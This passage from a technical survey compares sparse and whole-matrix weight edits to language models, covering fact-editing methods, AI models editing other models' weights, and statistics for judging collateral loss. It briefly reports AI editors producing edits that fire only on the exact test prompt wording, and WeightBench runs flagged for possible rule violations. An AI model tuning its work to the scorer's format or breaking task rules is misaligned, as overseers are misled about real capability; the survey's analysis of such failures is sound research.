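Editing 100% of neurons instead of 5% raised accuracy on the distracting problems by 2.6 points and lowered it on the original ones by 3.8. Editing more heads did not lower accuracy on the original problems. Each figure is based on 500 answers, so differences of two or three points could be chance.

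The best share of heads to edit also varied between models. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy on the distracting problems, which the edit was meant to improve, was 88% after editing 41 heads but only 79% after editing 824. Accuracy on the original problems was nearly the same, at 94% and 93%.

Even the 100% rows don't describe a whole-matrix edit, because SWEET never edits units whose average contribution to the direction is zero or negative. Fu and colleagues did make whole-matrix edits with ThinkEdit, an earlier method for editing attention heads that they adapted as a baseline. They used 85 problems per model.

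| Share of all heads edited with ThinkEdit | Original problems | Distracting details |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.6 | 68.0 |
| 5% | 86.4 | 76.7 |
| 25% | 87.1 | 66.6 |
| 100% | 69.2 | 60.2 |

Editing every head lowered the score on the original problems by 17 points, while editing 5% of heads barely lowered it and produced the largest gain on the distracting ones. This is the strongest result in favour of sparse edits to attention heads, because only the number of edited heads changed. But Fu and colleagues tested nothing between 25%, where the loss had not yet appeared, and 100%, so the result doesn't show that an edit must be very sparse to be safe.

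Their settings for Steer2Edit suggest the same conclusion, but less clearly. With edits to neurons only and ρ = 0.3, lowering η from 0.3 to 0.1 reduced accuracy on the original problems from 86.4% to 67.3%. The same change lowers the cosine cut-off from 0.09 to 0.03. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, about one in 18 randomly oriented columns would pass the lower cut-off, and practically none would pass the higher one. The edit with η = 0.1 therefore probably changed many neurons with no real connection to the behaviour.

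However, the lower η also makes most individual edits larger. For example, a neuron with a cosine of 0.1 gets an edit strength of 0.26 instead of 0.05. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the harm comes from editing more neurons and how much comes from editing them more strongly.

SWEET normally removes one direction from neurons and another from heads. In a final comparison on the full sets of test problems, Fu and colleagues removed both directions from both kinds of unit. Average accuracy on the original problems was 63.6% with this wider edit, compared with 67.2% for the normal version and 65.2% for the unedited models. On the distracting problems, it was 63.1%, compared with 65.5% for the normal version. The wider edit also combined directions and units in ways that the normal version doesn't, so its breadth may not be the only reason for the lower accuracy.

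### Masking the update for a fact

Liu and colleagues compared NMKE with whole-matrix methods on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, applying 2,000 edits one at a time. NMKE masks the update so that only selected neurons change. It follows AlphaEdit's procedure up to the masking step, so AlphaEdit is the most informative baseline. Each cell gives efficacy, generality and locality in per cent.

| Edits | zsRE: AlphaEdit | zsRE: NMKE | CounterFact: AlphaEdit | CounterFact: NMKE |
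|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 / 98 / 97 | 93 / 90 / 95 | 100 / 60 / 85 | 92 / 51 / 86 |
| 100 | 99 / 95 / 86 | 95 / 95 / 86 | 99 / 80 / 71 | 97 / 56 / 80 |
| 500 | 96 / 87 / 71 | 96 / 87 / 82 | 99 / 75 / 44 | 99 / 58 / 60 |
| 1,000 | 93 / 84 / 58 | 95 / 85 / 77 | 99 / 76 / 32 | 99 / 65 / 50 |
| 1,500 | 62 / 54 / 14 | 94 / 86 / 74 | 71 / 55 / 19 | 98 / 65 / 43 |
| 2,000 | 32 / 28 / 6 | 94 / 85 / 71 | 22 / 13 / 4 | 98 / 67 / 38 |

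The zsRE results at 500 and 1,000 edits are the fairest comparison because the two methods had almost the same efficacy and generality. NMKE's locality was 11 and 19 points higher. On CounterFact it was 16 and 18 points higher, but NMKE's edits carried over to other wordings less often (58% against 75%, and 65% against 76%), so some of that locality advantage may come from weaker edits.

At ten edits, NMKE had about the same locality as AlphaEdit and lower efficacy on both datasets. Its benefit seems to come from limiting how damage builds up.

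The gaps are widest at 1,500 and 2,000 edits, where the model NMKE is compared with has largely stopped working. Whole-matrix editing doesn't always fail this early. In *BetaEdit*, two whole-matrix methods still worked well after 5,000 single edits to Llama-3-8B, although that study used a different version of the model and different scoring rules.

ROME and MEMIT are even less useful as baselines here, because their efficacy on zsRE had fallen to 10% and 6% by the 100th edit. After ten edits, when all three methods still worked, locality was 95% with NMKE, 89% with MEMIT and 64% with ROME. Editing few neurons does not protect other knowledge if the method chooses or changes them badly. Knowledge Neurons, an older neuron-level method, had an efficacy of only 14% after ten edits and a locality of zero after 100.

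### General ability after NMKE

NMKE also preserved more general ability late in the run. By 1,500 edits, AlphaEdit had reduced accuracy on GSM8K and HumanEval to zero. Liu and colleagues report scores after 2,000 NMKE edits for four ways of selecting neurons, including the standard one.

| Test | Lowest of the four | Highest of the four |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.1 | 62.3 |
| GSM8K | 69.5 | 73.2 |
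| CommonsenseQA | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| BBH | 40.9 | 41.3 |
| HumanEval | 25.0 | 39.6 |

As a rough reference, Ikram and colleagues measured 69.5% on MMLU and 73.5% on GSM8K for the unedited model. The NMKE models had probably lost some knowledge but little arithmetic ability. After 5,000 edits, they still scored 59% on MMLU.

The size of NMKE's advantage over AlphaEdit at equal efficacy is less clear. Liu and colleagues plot the benchmark scores as curves and claim a significant advantage over all other methods beyond 1,000 edits. AlphaEdit's edits also begin to fail at that point, so the comparison can no longer distinguish better retention under NMKE from a general collapse under AlphaEdit.

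### How much of the benefit comes from the mask?

Liu and colleagues ran two further experiments on the role of sparsity. In one, they replaced the mask with a soft version that changes every neuron but scales each change by the neuron's score. In the other, they edited only the neurons that their method had selected as both general and specific, or only those selected as one of the two. The table gives results after 1,000 zsRE edits.

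| Update | Efficacy | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, no mask | 93 | 84 | 58 |
| Soft mask | 96 | 87 | 67 |
| NMKE | 95 | 85 | 77 |
| Neurons selected as one type only | 82 | 70 | 82 |
| Neurons selected as both types | 72 | 60 | 84 |

The first three versions succeeded about equally often, but locality rose by 9 or 10 points with each step towards a sparser update. This is good evidence that the mask does more than weaken the edit. The last two rows show the usual trade-off, where locality rises further but efficacy falls by a large amount.

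(The paper also gives results labelled as 2,000 edits for these variants. Its figures for NMKE there match those in the main comparison for 1,500, so the results after 1,000 edits are safer to use.)

The ranking method mattered less than the mask. With three ways of scoring neurons, locality after 1,000 edits was between 77% and 81%, and efficacy was 94% or 95%. However, Liu and colleagues don't report a mask of randomly chosen neurons among these comparisons. That would show whether the edit needs relevant neurons or only fewer of them.

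NMKE is also much less sparse than its name suggests. Its standard settings select 30–40% of the neurons in an edited layer as general and 20–30% as specific, so one edit changes 30–70% of the columns, depending on how much the two sets overlap. Different edits can select different columns, so a thousand edits could change nearly the whole matrix. If so, untouched columns can't explain the method's locality, which more likely comes from each edit interfering with fewer of the others.

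### Rewriting a few neurons per fact

FiNE is far sparser, editing about 20 neurons per fact, and has a larger locality advantage. Pan and colleagues compared it with other methods on GPT-J, using the false Wikidata facts in KnowEdit.

| Method | Efficacy | Other attributes of the subject unchanged | Other correct answers kept | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 21.5 | | | 612.3 |
| ROME | 99.2 | 37.4 | 33.1 | 600.0 |
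| MEMIT | 99.5 | 53.2 | 40.7 | 591.6 |
| LoRA | 100.0 | 25.7 | 51.4 | 595.8 |
| FiNE | 99.8 | 84.2 | 54.2 | 545.7 |

All four methods nearly always made the intended edit, so failed edits don't explain FiNE's locality. FiNE's edits also carried over better to other names for the subject, with 90.6% accuracy versus 74.1% for ROME and 56.5% for MEMIT.

The other two measures are less favourable to FiNE. Its text was clearly more repetitive than that of the whole-matrix methods, despite its repetition penalty. On questions with several correct answers, FiNE scored only 2.8 points higher than LoRA, which is a dense edit, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

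FiNE's large advantage on the subject's other attributes may come mostly from how it chooses neurons rather than from sparsity. Its choice depends on both the subject and the relation, while ROME's and MEMIT's keys depend only on the subject. KnowEdit's locality questions test this difference by checking whether editing one relation changes the subject's other relations.

The methods also edit different layers and minimise different objectives. To measure how much sparsity contributes, researchers would need to train a whole-matrix update with the same prompts, layers and objective.

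## Does changing fewer weights mean doing less damage?

The number of changed weights is a poor guide to damage because damage also depends on how large the changes are, how often the affected neurons are active, and how much the rest of the model depends on them. Deleting a single weight can leave a model unable to complete a simple sentence, while some updates can lose four-fifths of their entries and still work as well as before.

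### How much of a fact edit is necessary?

Most of a MEMIT update seems to be unnecessary. Li and Chu (2025), in *AdaEdit*, calculated updates for 500 facts on Llama-2 7B and set 80% of the entries to zero, keeping either the largest 20% or a random 20%. Neither version reduced overall editing performance, and results on GPT-J were consistent.

Over a long run of edits, the sparser updates preserved slightly more than the full ones, as we would expect, because the dropped entries add little to the new facts but can still disturb the outputs for other keys. The gain may have been small because the accumulated change was so large. With full MEMIT updates, the norm of the edited matrix rose from 116.6 to 121.7 over the first 100 edits, then to 6,307 after 500 and 9,291 after 1,000. A random fifth of an update's entries still has about 45% of the update's norm (the square root of 0.2), and the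 largest fifth has more, so dropping the rest can do little to limit growth this large.

Li and Chu preserved performance much better with a different procedure. They used singular value decomposition (SVD) to write the update as a sum of rank-one parts, each with a singular value that measures its strength. They kept the strongest parts, made the vectors in those parts sparse, and rebuilt the update.

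Even a random fifth of the entries was enough to insert the facts, which suggests that the update spreads the information redundantly over the matrix rather than storing it in a few particular weights.

### Masks that reverse an edit

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a small set of weights that edits of many different facts all need. They trained a single mask K of ones and zeros on 3,000 CounterFact edits and multiplied it entry by entry with each edited matrix:

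(W + ΔW) ∘ K

A zero in the mask deletes the whole weight, including its original value. Training rewarded masks that made the old answer more probable than the new one, and penalised the number of deleted weights and the KL divergence from the original model. Holmov and colleagues then tested the mask on edits that weren't used to train it. The last three columns give perplexity on Wikipedia text.

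| Edits | Weights deleted from the layer | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed | Original model | After editing | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 17.8 | 44.5 | 25.7 |
| ROME, Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 9.5 | 9.6 | 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 7.4 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 17.8 | 17.9 | 19.0 |
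| MEMIT, Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 7.4 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

An edit counts as reversed if the old answer is more probable than the new one, which is a lenient test. On unseen edits, the masked model's top prediction matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of cases.

When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask before editing, the success rate of new edits fell from 98% to 38%. Edits of unrelated facts therefore depend heavily on the same small part of the matrix. This partly supports row-level editing, because a minority of the weights carries much of an edit's effect, but those weights aren't specific to the fact. Deleting them also raised perplexity further in four of the six cases, though by less than 0.1 in one.

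Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT write an unusually strong signal into the residual stream, and that attention in later layers concentrates on this signal, which suppresses the old fact without erasing it. This could help explain why Hase and colleagues found, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), that the place where a model appears to store a fact is a poor guide to where editing works best. If an edit works by suppressing the old fact, the editor doesn't need to find where the model stores it, so high efficacy is weak evidence that a row-level method has chosen the right neurons.

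### Deleting one weight

A ROME edit to LLaMA-2 changes about 45 million weights and usually leaves the model working. But some models contain a "super weight", a single weight whose deletion does far more harm.

Changing even one weight can badly damage a model. In an informal experiment on OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, setting a single weight in an early MLP output matrix to zero raised perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text from 17.4 to 2,884. The damaged model continued "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in" with "the ocean" and then repeated itself.

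The experimenter then froze the damaged model and trained a correction to only the matrix row that had contained the deleted weight, aiming to reproduce the original model's predictions. The average prediction loss had risen from 2.86 to 7.97, and the correction lowered it to 3.23, recovering 92.7% of the increase. The repaired model again placed Tokyo in Japan.

This correction relied on tens of entries, and keeping only the 16 largest worked much worse. Its norm was 3.0, compared with 1.1 for the whole original row. It therefore rebuilt one coordinate of the residual stream from the activations of other neurons, rather than simply restoring the missing weight.

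With 92.7% of the loss recovered, perplexity was still 25.2, which is 45% above its original value. Perplexity is also insensitive to individual facts, so the 92.7% figure doesn't measure how much knowledge was recovered. The result comes from one informal study of one weight in one model.

### Editing 0.016% of a model

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published a much-discussed example of a sparse edit. They gave GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B and let it run the small model on practice problems up to 50 times. Astra edited the weights without using gradients, an approach the researchers call weight-space programming.

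Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) lists the reported results. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style maths problems.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Answers that ran into the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Before the edit, the model tended to repeat itself until it reached the 32,768-token limit, so it rarely gave an answer. The edit mostly removed this obstacle. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) found that the unedited model already solves 41.0% of the MATH-500 problems with its reasoning mode turned off. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, Astra could raise the score of Gemma 3 270M, which seldom repeats itself this way, only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

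Syed ran the edited model with reasoning turned off, where loops matter less. Its score on MATH-500 fell from 41.0% to 37.2%, which could be chance (p = 0.07), while GSM8K rose from 55.5% to 57.3% and HumanEval from 34.1% to 36.6%. None of the three benchmarks tests factual recall, so the gains are little evidence about collateral loss.

Syed also worked out what Astra had done. The edit covers 64 columns in each of two MLP output matrices, and on those columns it has the form

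W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

where u is a direction linked to the loops. This is the masked projection from earlier with a strength of 6, so a neuron that used to write 1 along u now writes −5. The edit has a small support, but its norm is six times that of removing the direction from the same columns.

Syed trained different-sized sets of weights on the model's own correct answers to other problems to test whether 131,072 weights is a small number for this purpose. The scores are for answers of at most 4,096 tokens.

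| Weights trained | How Syed chose them | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 15.4% |
| 140 | Largest gradients | 39.0% |
| 1,398 | Largest gradients | 42.9% |
| 1,398 | At random | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | Largest gradients | 45.5% |
| 139,750 | At random | 43.4% |

With 1,398 weights, the choice of weights decided whether the edit worked. With about as many as Astra changed, a random choice did almost as well as a deliberate one. Changing 0.016% of a model therefore isn't evidence of precision in itself. (The random edits aren't a direct control for Astra's, which scored only about 19% with such short answers and needs a longer limit.)

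### Few weights, every token

Syed's smaller edits show why a sparse edit can have broad effects. Of the 1,398 weights with the largest gradients, 888 were in four columns of attention output matrices in the first three layers. The inputs to these columns barely vary across tokens. One had an average activation of −2.69 and a standard deviation of 0.07.

If column c receives an almost constant activation μ, adding a vector Δ to that column adds nearly the same vector,

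b = μΔ

to the residual stream at every token. To check this, Syed trained only the four columns, which contain 4,096 weights. On 96 problems, the resulting model scored 42.7%. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model, one for each layer, gave 45.8%, while the unedited model scored 11.5%. An edit to about 0.0005% of the weights had changed the model's computation on every token of every text.

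These columns are active on nearly every token, so editing them lacks the usual protection of a row-level edit. Syed's 139,750-weight edit, which was not confined to them, may have done some harm to programming ability. HumanEval fell from 34.1% to 29.3% with reasoning turned off, but that drop could be chance (p = 0.15).

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Claude Opus 5.5 (a model from Anthropic) repaired the loops by changing weights near the looping model's output. It rescaled the final normalisation step and adjusted the scores of the word "Wait" and the marker that ends the reasoning. That model's MATH-500 score rose from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%. Rescaling the normalisation makes the model's choice of words more random, so it affects every prediction. Rescaling alone accounted for about a third of the gain in mathematics and nearly all of the gain on IFEval.

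In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra search three separate times for an edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B. All three searches ended with a change to the same MLP output matrix.

| Values changed | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| 1,023, all in one column | 29.5 |
| 1,037,572 | 5.0 |
| 1,981,083 | 27.3 |

The smallest edit achieved the largest gain, and the two larger ones differed greatly in effect. The main edit for mathematics also raised the score on IFEval from 21.4% to 33.6% and on SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, from 1.4% to 21.5%. These side effects were improvements, but they show that a narrow edit can affect performance well outside its target.

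A stronger model had fewer errors for edits to fix. Qwen3.5-9B scored 97.7% on MATH-500 before editing and 97.4% with the candidate edit that Hu and colleagues tested. Across all their experiments, Astra kept the original weights in six of 16 searches.

### When an edit works for only one wording

Sparse edits can preserve a model's behavior on unrelated text because few inputs trigger them. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, asked leading models to edit Qwen2.5-0.5B so that it could do simple word tasks, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. The editing models received 16 examples per task and the exact format of the test prompts.

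Claude Fable 5.1 changed a median of 8,512 weights, or 0.002% of the model. In the runs it finished, average accuracy was 88.5%, close to the 89.3% that the unedited model reached with 16 examples in its prompt. Perplexity and accuracy on easy science questions stayed the same.

Skianis and Likas then rephrased the test prompts as questions and answers.

| Method | Accuracy with the new wording |
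|---|---|
| Edit by Fable 5.1 | 13% |
| Rank-one update trained by gradient descent | 48% |
| 16 examples in the prompt, no edit | 89% |

The trained rank-one update changed about 4.4 million weights, roughly 500 times as many as a typical edit by Fable 5.1, and carried over better to reworded requests. A common design in the sparse edits explains the difference. Fable 5.1 takes a neuron that is almost always inactive and rewrites its incoming weights to respond to the format of the prompt and its outgoing weights to add a vector for the task. The neuron stays inactive on ordinary text, so perplexity doesn't change, but it also stays inactive when someone asks for the same thing in different words, so the edit has no effect.

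The low score reflects a failure to generalize, not collateral loss. But it affects how we should read good locality scores, since an edit that responds only to one sentence pattern will pass nearly any test on unrelated text. In a further experiment, Skianis and Likas showed the editor four wordings and told it they would score the average. Over 18 runs, average accuracy rose from 32% to 78%, while accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%. The median edit grew to 8.7 million weights.

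Some of the edits also caused collateral loss. Across the 16 models edited by Google's Gemini 4 Argon, accuracy on the other word tasks, with examples in the prompt, fell by an average of 13 points. In two of these models, only 4,478 weights had changed. Perplexity was a poor warning of this loss, because it rose by more than one point in only two of the 16 models.

Larger edits can do much more damage, but their size doesn't determine the damage. In an experiment without labelled examples, Gemini wrote two arithmetic circuits into the model, each using about ten million weights. Both gave the right answer for every unseen number. Perplexity on ordinary text rose to 34 after one edit and to 752,686 after the other.

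### Scoring damage directly

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested how well language models can edit other networks and treated damage and edit size as separate quantities. Their score is

S = G · exp(−2.23D) · (1 − 0.1u) · (1 − 0.1c)

G is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves, and D is the drop on other benchmarks, such as MMLU. The edit's size u and compute c are fractions of the task's limits. A 10-point drop on the other benchmarks lowers the score by 20%, while an edit at the size limit lowers it by 10%.

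WeightBench has 13 tasks that involve repairing a network, such as a language model that loops or flatters the user, or a small control network. Five editing models had average scores from 0.187 to 0.571, although the highest-scoring model attempted only nine of the tasks. Marasini and colleagues conclude that such systems can't yet patch language models without damaging other abilities.

The combined score doesn't show how much of an edit's shortfall comes from damage. Without the two small penalties, an edit would score 0.4 if it achieved 40% of the possible improvement and did no harm, or if it achieved all of the improvement but lost 41 points elsewhere. The scores are also lower bounds, because Marasini and colleagues gave zero to every run that their automatic audit flagged for a possible rule violation, and they hadn't yet reviewed those runs.

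WeightBench also restricts trial and error, which may partly explain why its results look worse than those in Takehi and colleagues' demonstration. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, points out that an editor may find a successful edit by search instead of by understanding the weights. An editor whose search is guided only by maths problems has no reason to avoid edits that harm abilities those problems don't use.

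### Why single weights may be the wrong unit

Deleting entries from an update can increase the damage. For example, a 2 × 2 update with the rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5) is the sum of a useful part, with 2 in every entry, and a harmful part, with the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Each entry of the update mixes the two. The singular values are 4 for the useful part and 1 for the harmful part, so SVD separates them exactly.

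Suppose the edit should change the output for the key (1, 1) and leave the output for (1, −1) alone.

| Version of the update | Entries changed | Change at the edited key | Change at the kept key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full update | 4 | (4, 4) | (1, −1) |
| Only the two largest entries | 2 | (2.5, 2.5) | (2.5, −2.5) |
| Only the larger singular value | 4 | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |

Dropping the update's two smaller entries halves the number of weights it changes, but it also weakens the intended change and makes the disturbance 2.5 times as large. Dropping the smaller singular value instead removes the disturbance completely, even though the update still changes every weight.

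*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) argues that real fine-tuning updates mix useful and harmful changes that are alike in size, sign and position but differ in their singular values. The useful part consists of a few strong components. The rest looks like random noise, which builds up over thousands of training steps because nothing in the training objective removes it.

Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven tasks and tested each resulting model on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points and 55 rose by at least three. They then tried to undo the losses while keeping the gains. Their method, DG-Hard, deletes every component of the update whose singular value is below a threshold. For a square matrix, the threshold is about 2.9 times the median singular value.

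| Method | What it changes in the update | Lost performance recovered | Gains on other benchmarks kept | Score on the trained task kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DG-Hard | Deletes small singular values | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
| WiSE-FT | Shrinks every entry equally | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |
| FAPM | Deletes selected entries | 86.9% | −6.2% | 77.8% |

FAPM, which selects individual entries, recovered more of the lost performance than the other methods, but it also removed all the gains on other benchmarks and more than a fifth of the score on the trained task. This fits the claim that individual entries are the wrong unit to select, although a different rule for choosing them might do better.

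These fine-tuning results don't carry over directly to edits of facts. A single ROME update has only one non-zero singular value, so it has no weaker components to filter out. With repeated edits, the largest singular values can also cause harm, since Ma and colleagues' PRUNE helped by shrinking them. An editor therefore can't assume that the strong components are useful and the weak ones harmful.

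## What makes a retention result trustworthy?

Many comparisons of edited models depend on score differences of a few points. A difference that small can be due to chance, and an edit can change many answers while barely changing the score. How an evaluator collects and grades the answers can matter even more.

### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone could ask. If a model answers a share p of N questions correctly, the 95% margin of error on its score is about

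1.96 √(p(1 − p)/N)

At 70% accuracy, the margin is 2.8 points for 1,000 questions and 0.8 points for MMLU's 14,042. For 200 questions it is 6.4 points.

These margins apply to a single score. A before-and-after comparison can be more precise, because both models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that exactly one of the models gets right. If the edit loses b correct answers and gains c on N questions, the score falls by (b − c)/N. If the edit does no net harm, each changed answer is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so b should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

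Suppose an edited model loses 30 correct answers out of 1,000 questions and gains 20. Its score falls by only one percentage point, although 50 answers have changed. If losses and gains were equally likely, at least 30 of the 50 changes would be losses about 10% of the time, so the fall isn't reliable evidence of harm. The table shows how much the meaning of a one-point fall can vary.

| Lost | Gained | Chance of at least this many losses without net harm | 95% margin on the fall |
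|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.1% | ±0.6 points |
| 30 | 20 | 10% | ±1.4 points |
| 105 | 95 | 26% | ±2.8 points |

Treating the two scores as independent would give a margin of about 4 points in every row. Kübler and colleagues calculate that this mistake overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 for typical compressed models, with 50% accuracy and 10% of answers changing between right and wrong. Their paired test detected a 0.79-point fall in a compressed Llama-3.1-8B (p < 0.0001).

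Failing to find harm isn't evidence that there was none. With 30 losses and 20 gains, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 0.4, so it includes zero but also falls of more than two points. To claim that an edit lowers the score by less than one point, an evaluator needs an interval that excludes any larger fall.

### How many questions are enough?

The number of questions needed depends on the share of answers that change, r, and the fall to detect, δ. From Kübler and colleagues' formula for the power of the test, an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the one-sided 5% level requires about

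N = 6.2 r/δ²

| Answers that change | To detect a fall of 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,100 | 770 | 340 |
| 10% | 6,200 | 1,500 | 690 |
| 20% | 12,400 | 3,100 | 1,400 |

The same numbers apply to ruling out a loss. If 10% of answers change and the edit does no net harm, 6,200 questions give an 80% chance of ruling out a one-point loss. Ikram and colleagues used 200 questions in each of five tests. If the same share of answers changed, the margin of error on the five-test average for each set of edits would be about 2 points, which is too wide to confirm a loss below 1%.

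Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping questions whose answers are unlikely to change, which let them shorten MMLU-Pro by almost half while keeping most of the informative questions. This is riskier for weight edits, because an update aimed at particular keys could damage a fact that the original model recalled confidently, and a shortened test might omit that fact.

### Why gains and losses cancel

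The best evidence on changed answers comes from compressed models. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six ways of storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Accuracy on seven benchmarks stayed within 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The flip rate also rose steadily when they pruned weights or removed whole layers, even while accuracy barely changed. Changes from one wrong answer to another don't count as flips, and including them would raise the MMLU figures by 43%.

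According to Dutta and colleagues, random damage corrects so many answers because a model's wrong answers have a smaller average lead in probability over the second most likely option. In Llama-2-70B, this lead averaged 0.76 on MMLU questions that the model got right and 0.43 on those it got wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. Compression to four bits changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

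Suppose such a model had 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones. It would lose 30 of the right answers and change 53 of the wrong ones. If a third to a half of those 53 changed to the correct option, the model would gain 18 to 26 right answers. Its score would fall by only about 0.4 to 1.2 points, even though 83 answers had changed.

A lucky gain doesn't replace a lost fact, so papers should report losses and gains separately. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) writes the new score in terms of the number of flips V and the share f of them that are gains:

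new score = old score + V(2f − 1)/N

If 50 answers flip, 20 from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong, a score of 0.70 falls only to 0.69. If the flips are evenly split, the score stays at 0.70 however many answers flip. Perplexity can also hide changes, because a lower probability for one token can offset a higher probability for another.

An evaluator can also look for changed decisions in ordinary text, which has no answer key. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with the originals. The share of positions at which the top token changed was close to the average total variation distance,

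½ Σ |p(t) − q(t)|

with a median ratio of 1.05. In the earlier example about TRT Haber's headquarters, where the probability of Ankara fell from 0.70 to 0.50, this distance is 0.25.

Changed decisions grow roughly with the square root of KL divergence, and the multiplier varied fourfold across combinations of model and text. In 11% of comparisons across different models and texts, the compressor that changed more decisions had the lower KL divergence, compared with 1% for total variation. KL is therefore a reasonable way to compare two edits only when the model and text are the same. Felicio didn't test fact edits, whose effects can concentrate on a few tokens, such as the ends of names.

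### Answers that change without an edit

A model's answers can change even when its weights don't, because computers round numbers as they calculate and the result depends on the order of the operations. Kübler and colleagues note that even a model that always picks the most probable token can write different text on different hardware, or when it processes a request alongside different ones. In Felicio's experiments, the two leading tokens had exactly equal scores at about 1% of positions in a typical case, so even a tiny disturbance could determine which one the model picked.

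Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, measured a larger effect. They studied whether models abandon correct answers when a user objects, and ran one model at three levels of numerical precision. In the two 16-bit formats, 88.4% and 89.6% of outcomes matched those in 32-bit, so about one in ten changed because of the arithmetic alone. An evaluator who ran the original model in one format and the edited model in another could mistake these changes for collateral loss.

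A difference between programs can be mistaken for an effect of an intervention. Aamir and Bin Adil used a separate program to remove directions from a model's activations during generation. With no intervention, Llama-3.1-8B produced repetitive loops in 13% of conversations in that program and in under 1% in their usual one. They therefore ran both sides of each comparison in the same program.

The way evaluators classify failures can reverse a result. When Aamir and Bin Adil counted only changes to a wrong answer, the odds of Qwen2.5-1.5B making such a change were 0.41 times as high after an emotional objection as after a plain one. When they also counted replies that withdrew the answer without giving another, the ratio was 1.47. But between 50% and 99% of the apparent withdrawals, depending on the model, were actually other kinds of replies, such as the model saying it had no friends when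 the prompt mentioned them. Wrong answers, refusals and unreadable text likewise need separate counts in tests of edited models.

The same paper describes a paired test that seems to contradict the overall rates. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, two kinds of objection unsettled 19.5% and 18.8% of answers, a gap of 0.7 points. In the paired test, only one kind caused a wrong answer on 33 questions, and only the other did on 10. If both calculations used the same questions and labels, the rates would differ by (33 − 10)/339, or 6.8 points, so the calculations must have counted different outcomes or different questions.

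### Letting the model finish its answer

A multiple-choice test includes the correct answer in the prompt, and teacher forcing gives the model the correct preceding tokens as it predicts each token of the answer. Both can overstate an edited model's abilities. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such help inflates the apparent success of fact edits. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 ordinary questions, and used edits to correct a model's wrong answers.

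On Llama-2, six methods averaged 38.5% when the model wrote its own answers, compared with about 96% under the usual procedure. Two of them, GRACE and WISE, store new facts in added components. The other four change the existing weights and averaged 52%, so the problem is serious for them but smaller than the six-method average suggests.

Yang and colleagues then varied the parts of the procedure separately on Llama-3-8B, using 3,000 single edits. Each row below differs from the one above it by one change.

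| Procedure | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Add an instruction to the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 |
| Let the model write its own tokens | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| Let another model judge the whole answer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 |
| Let the answer run until the model stops | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 |

Scores drop most when evaluators stop cutting the output at the length of the correct answer. An edited model might name Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then keep repeating his name, which the cut-off would hide. Such a model has stored the fact but fails to stop after giving it, so the low score isn't purely a failure to learn.

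The evaluation procedure also affects locality scores. After 1,000 successive fine-tuning edits, Llama-2 scored 42.0% under the usual procedure, which uses teacher forcing, and 7.2% when it generated answers freely. Mistral-7B scored 57.3% and 20.4%. Teacher forcing can therefore greatly overstate how much retained knowledge would appear in the model's answers to users.

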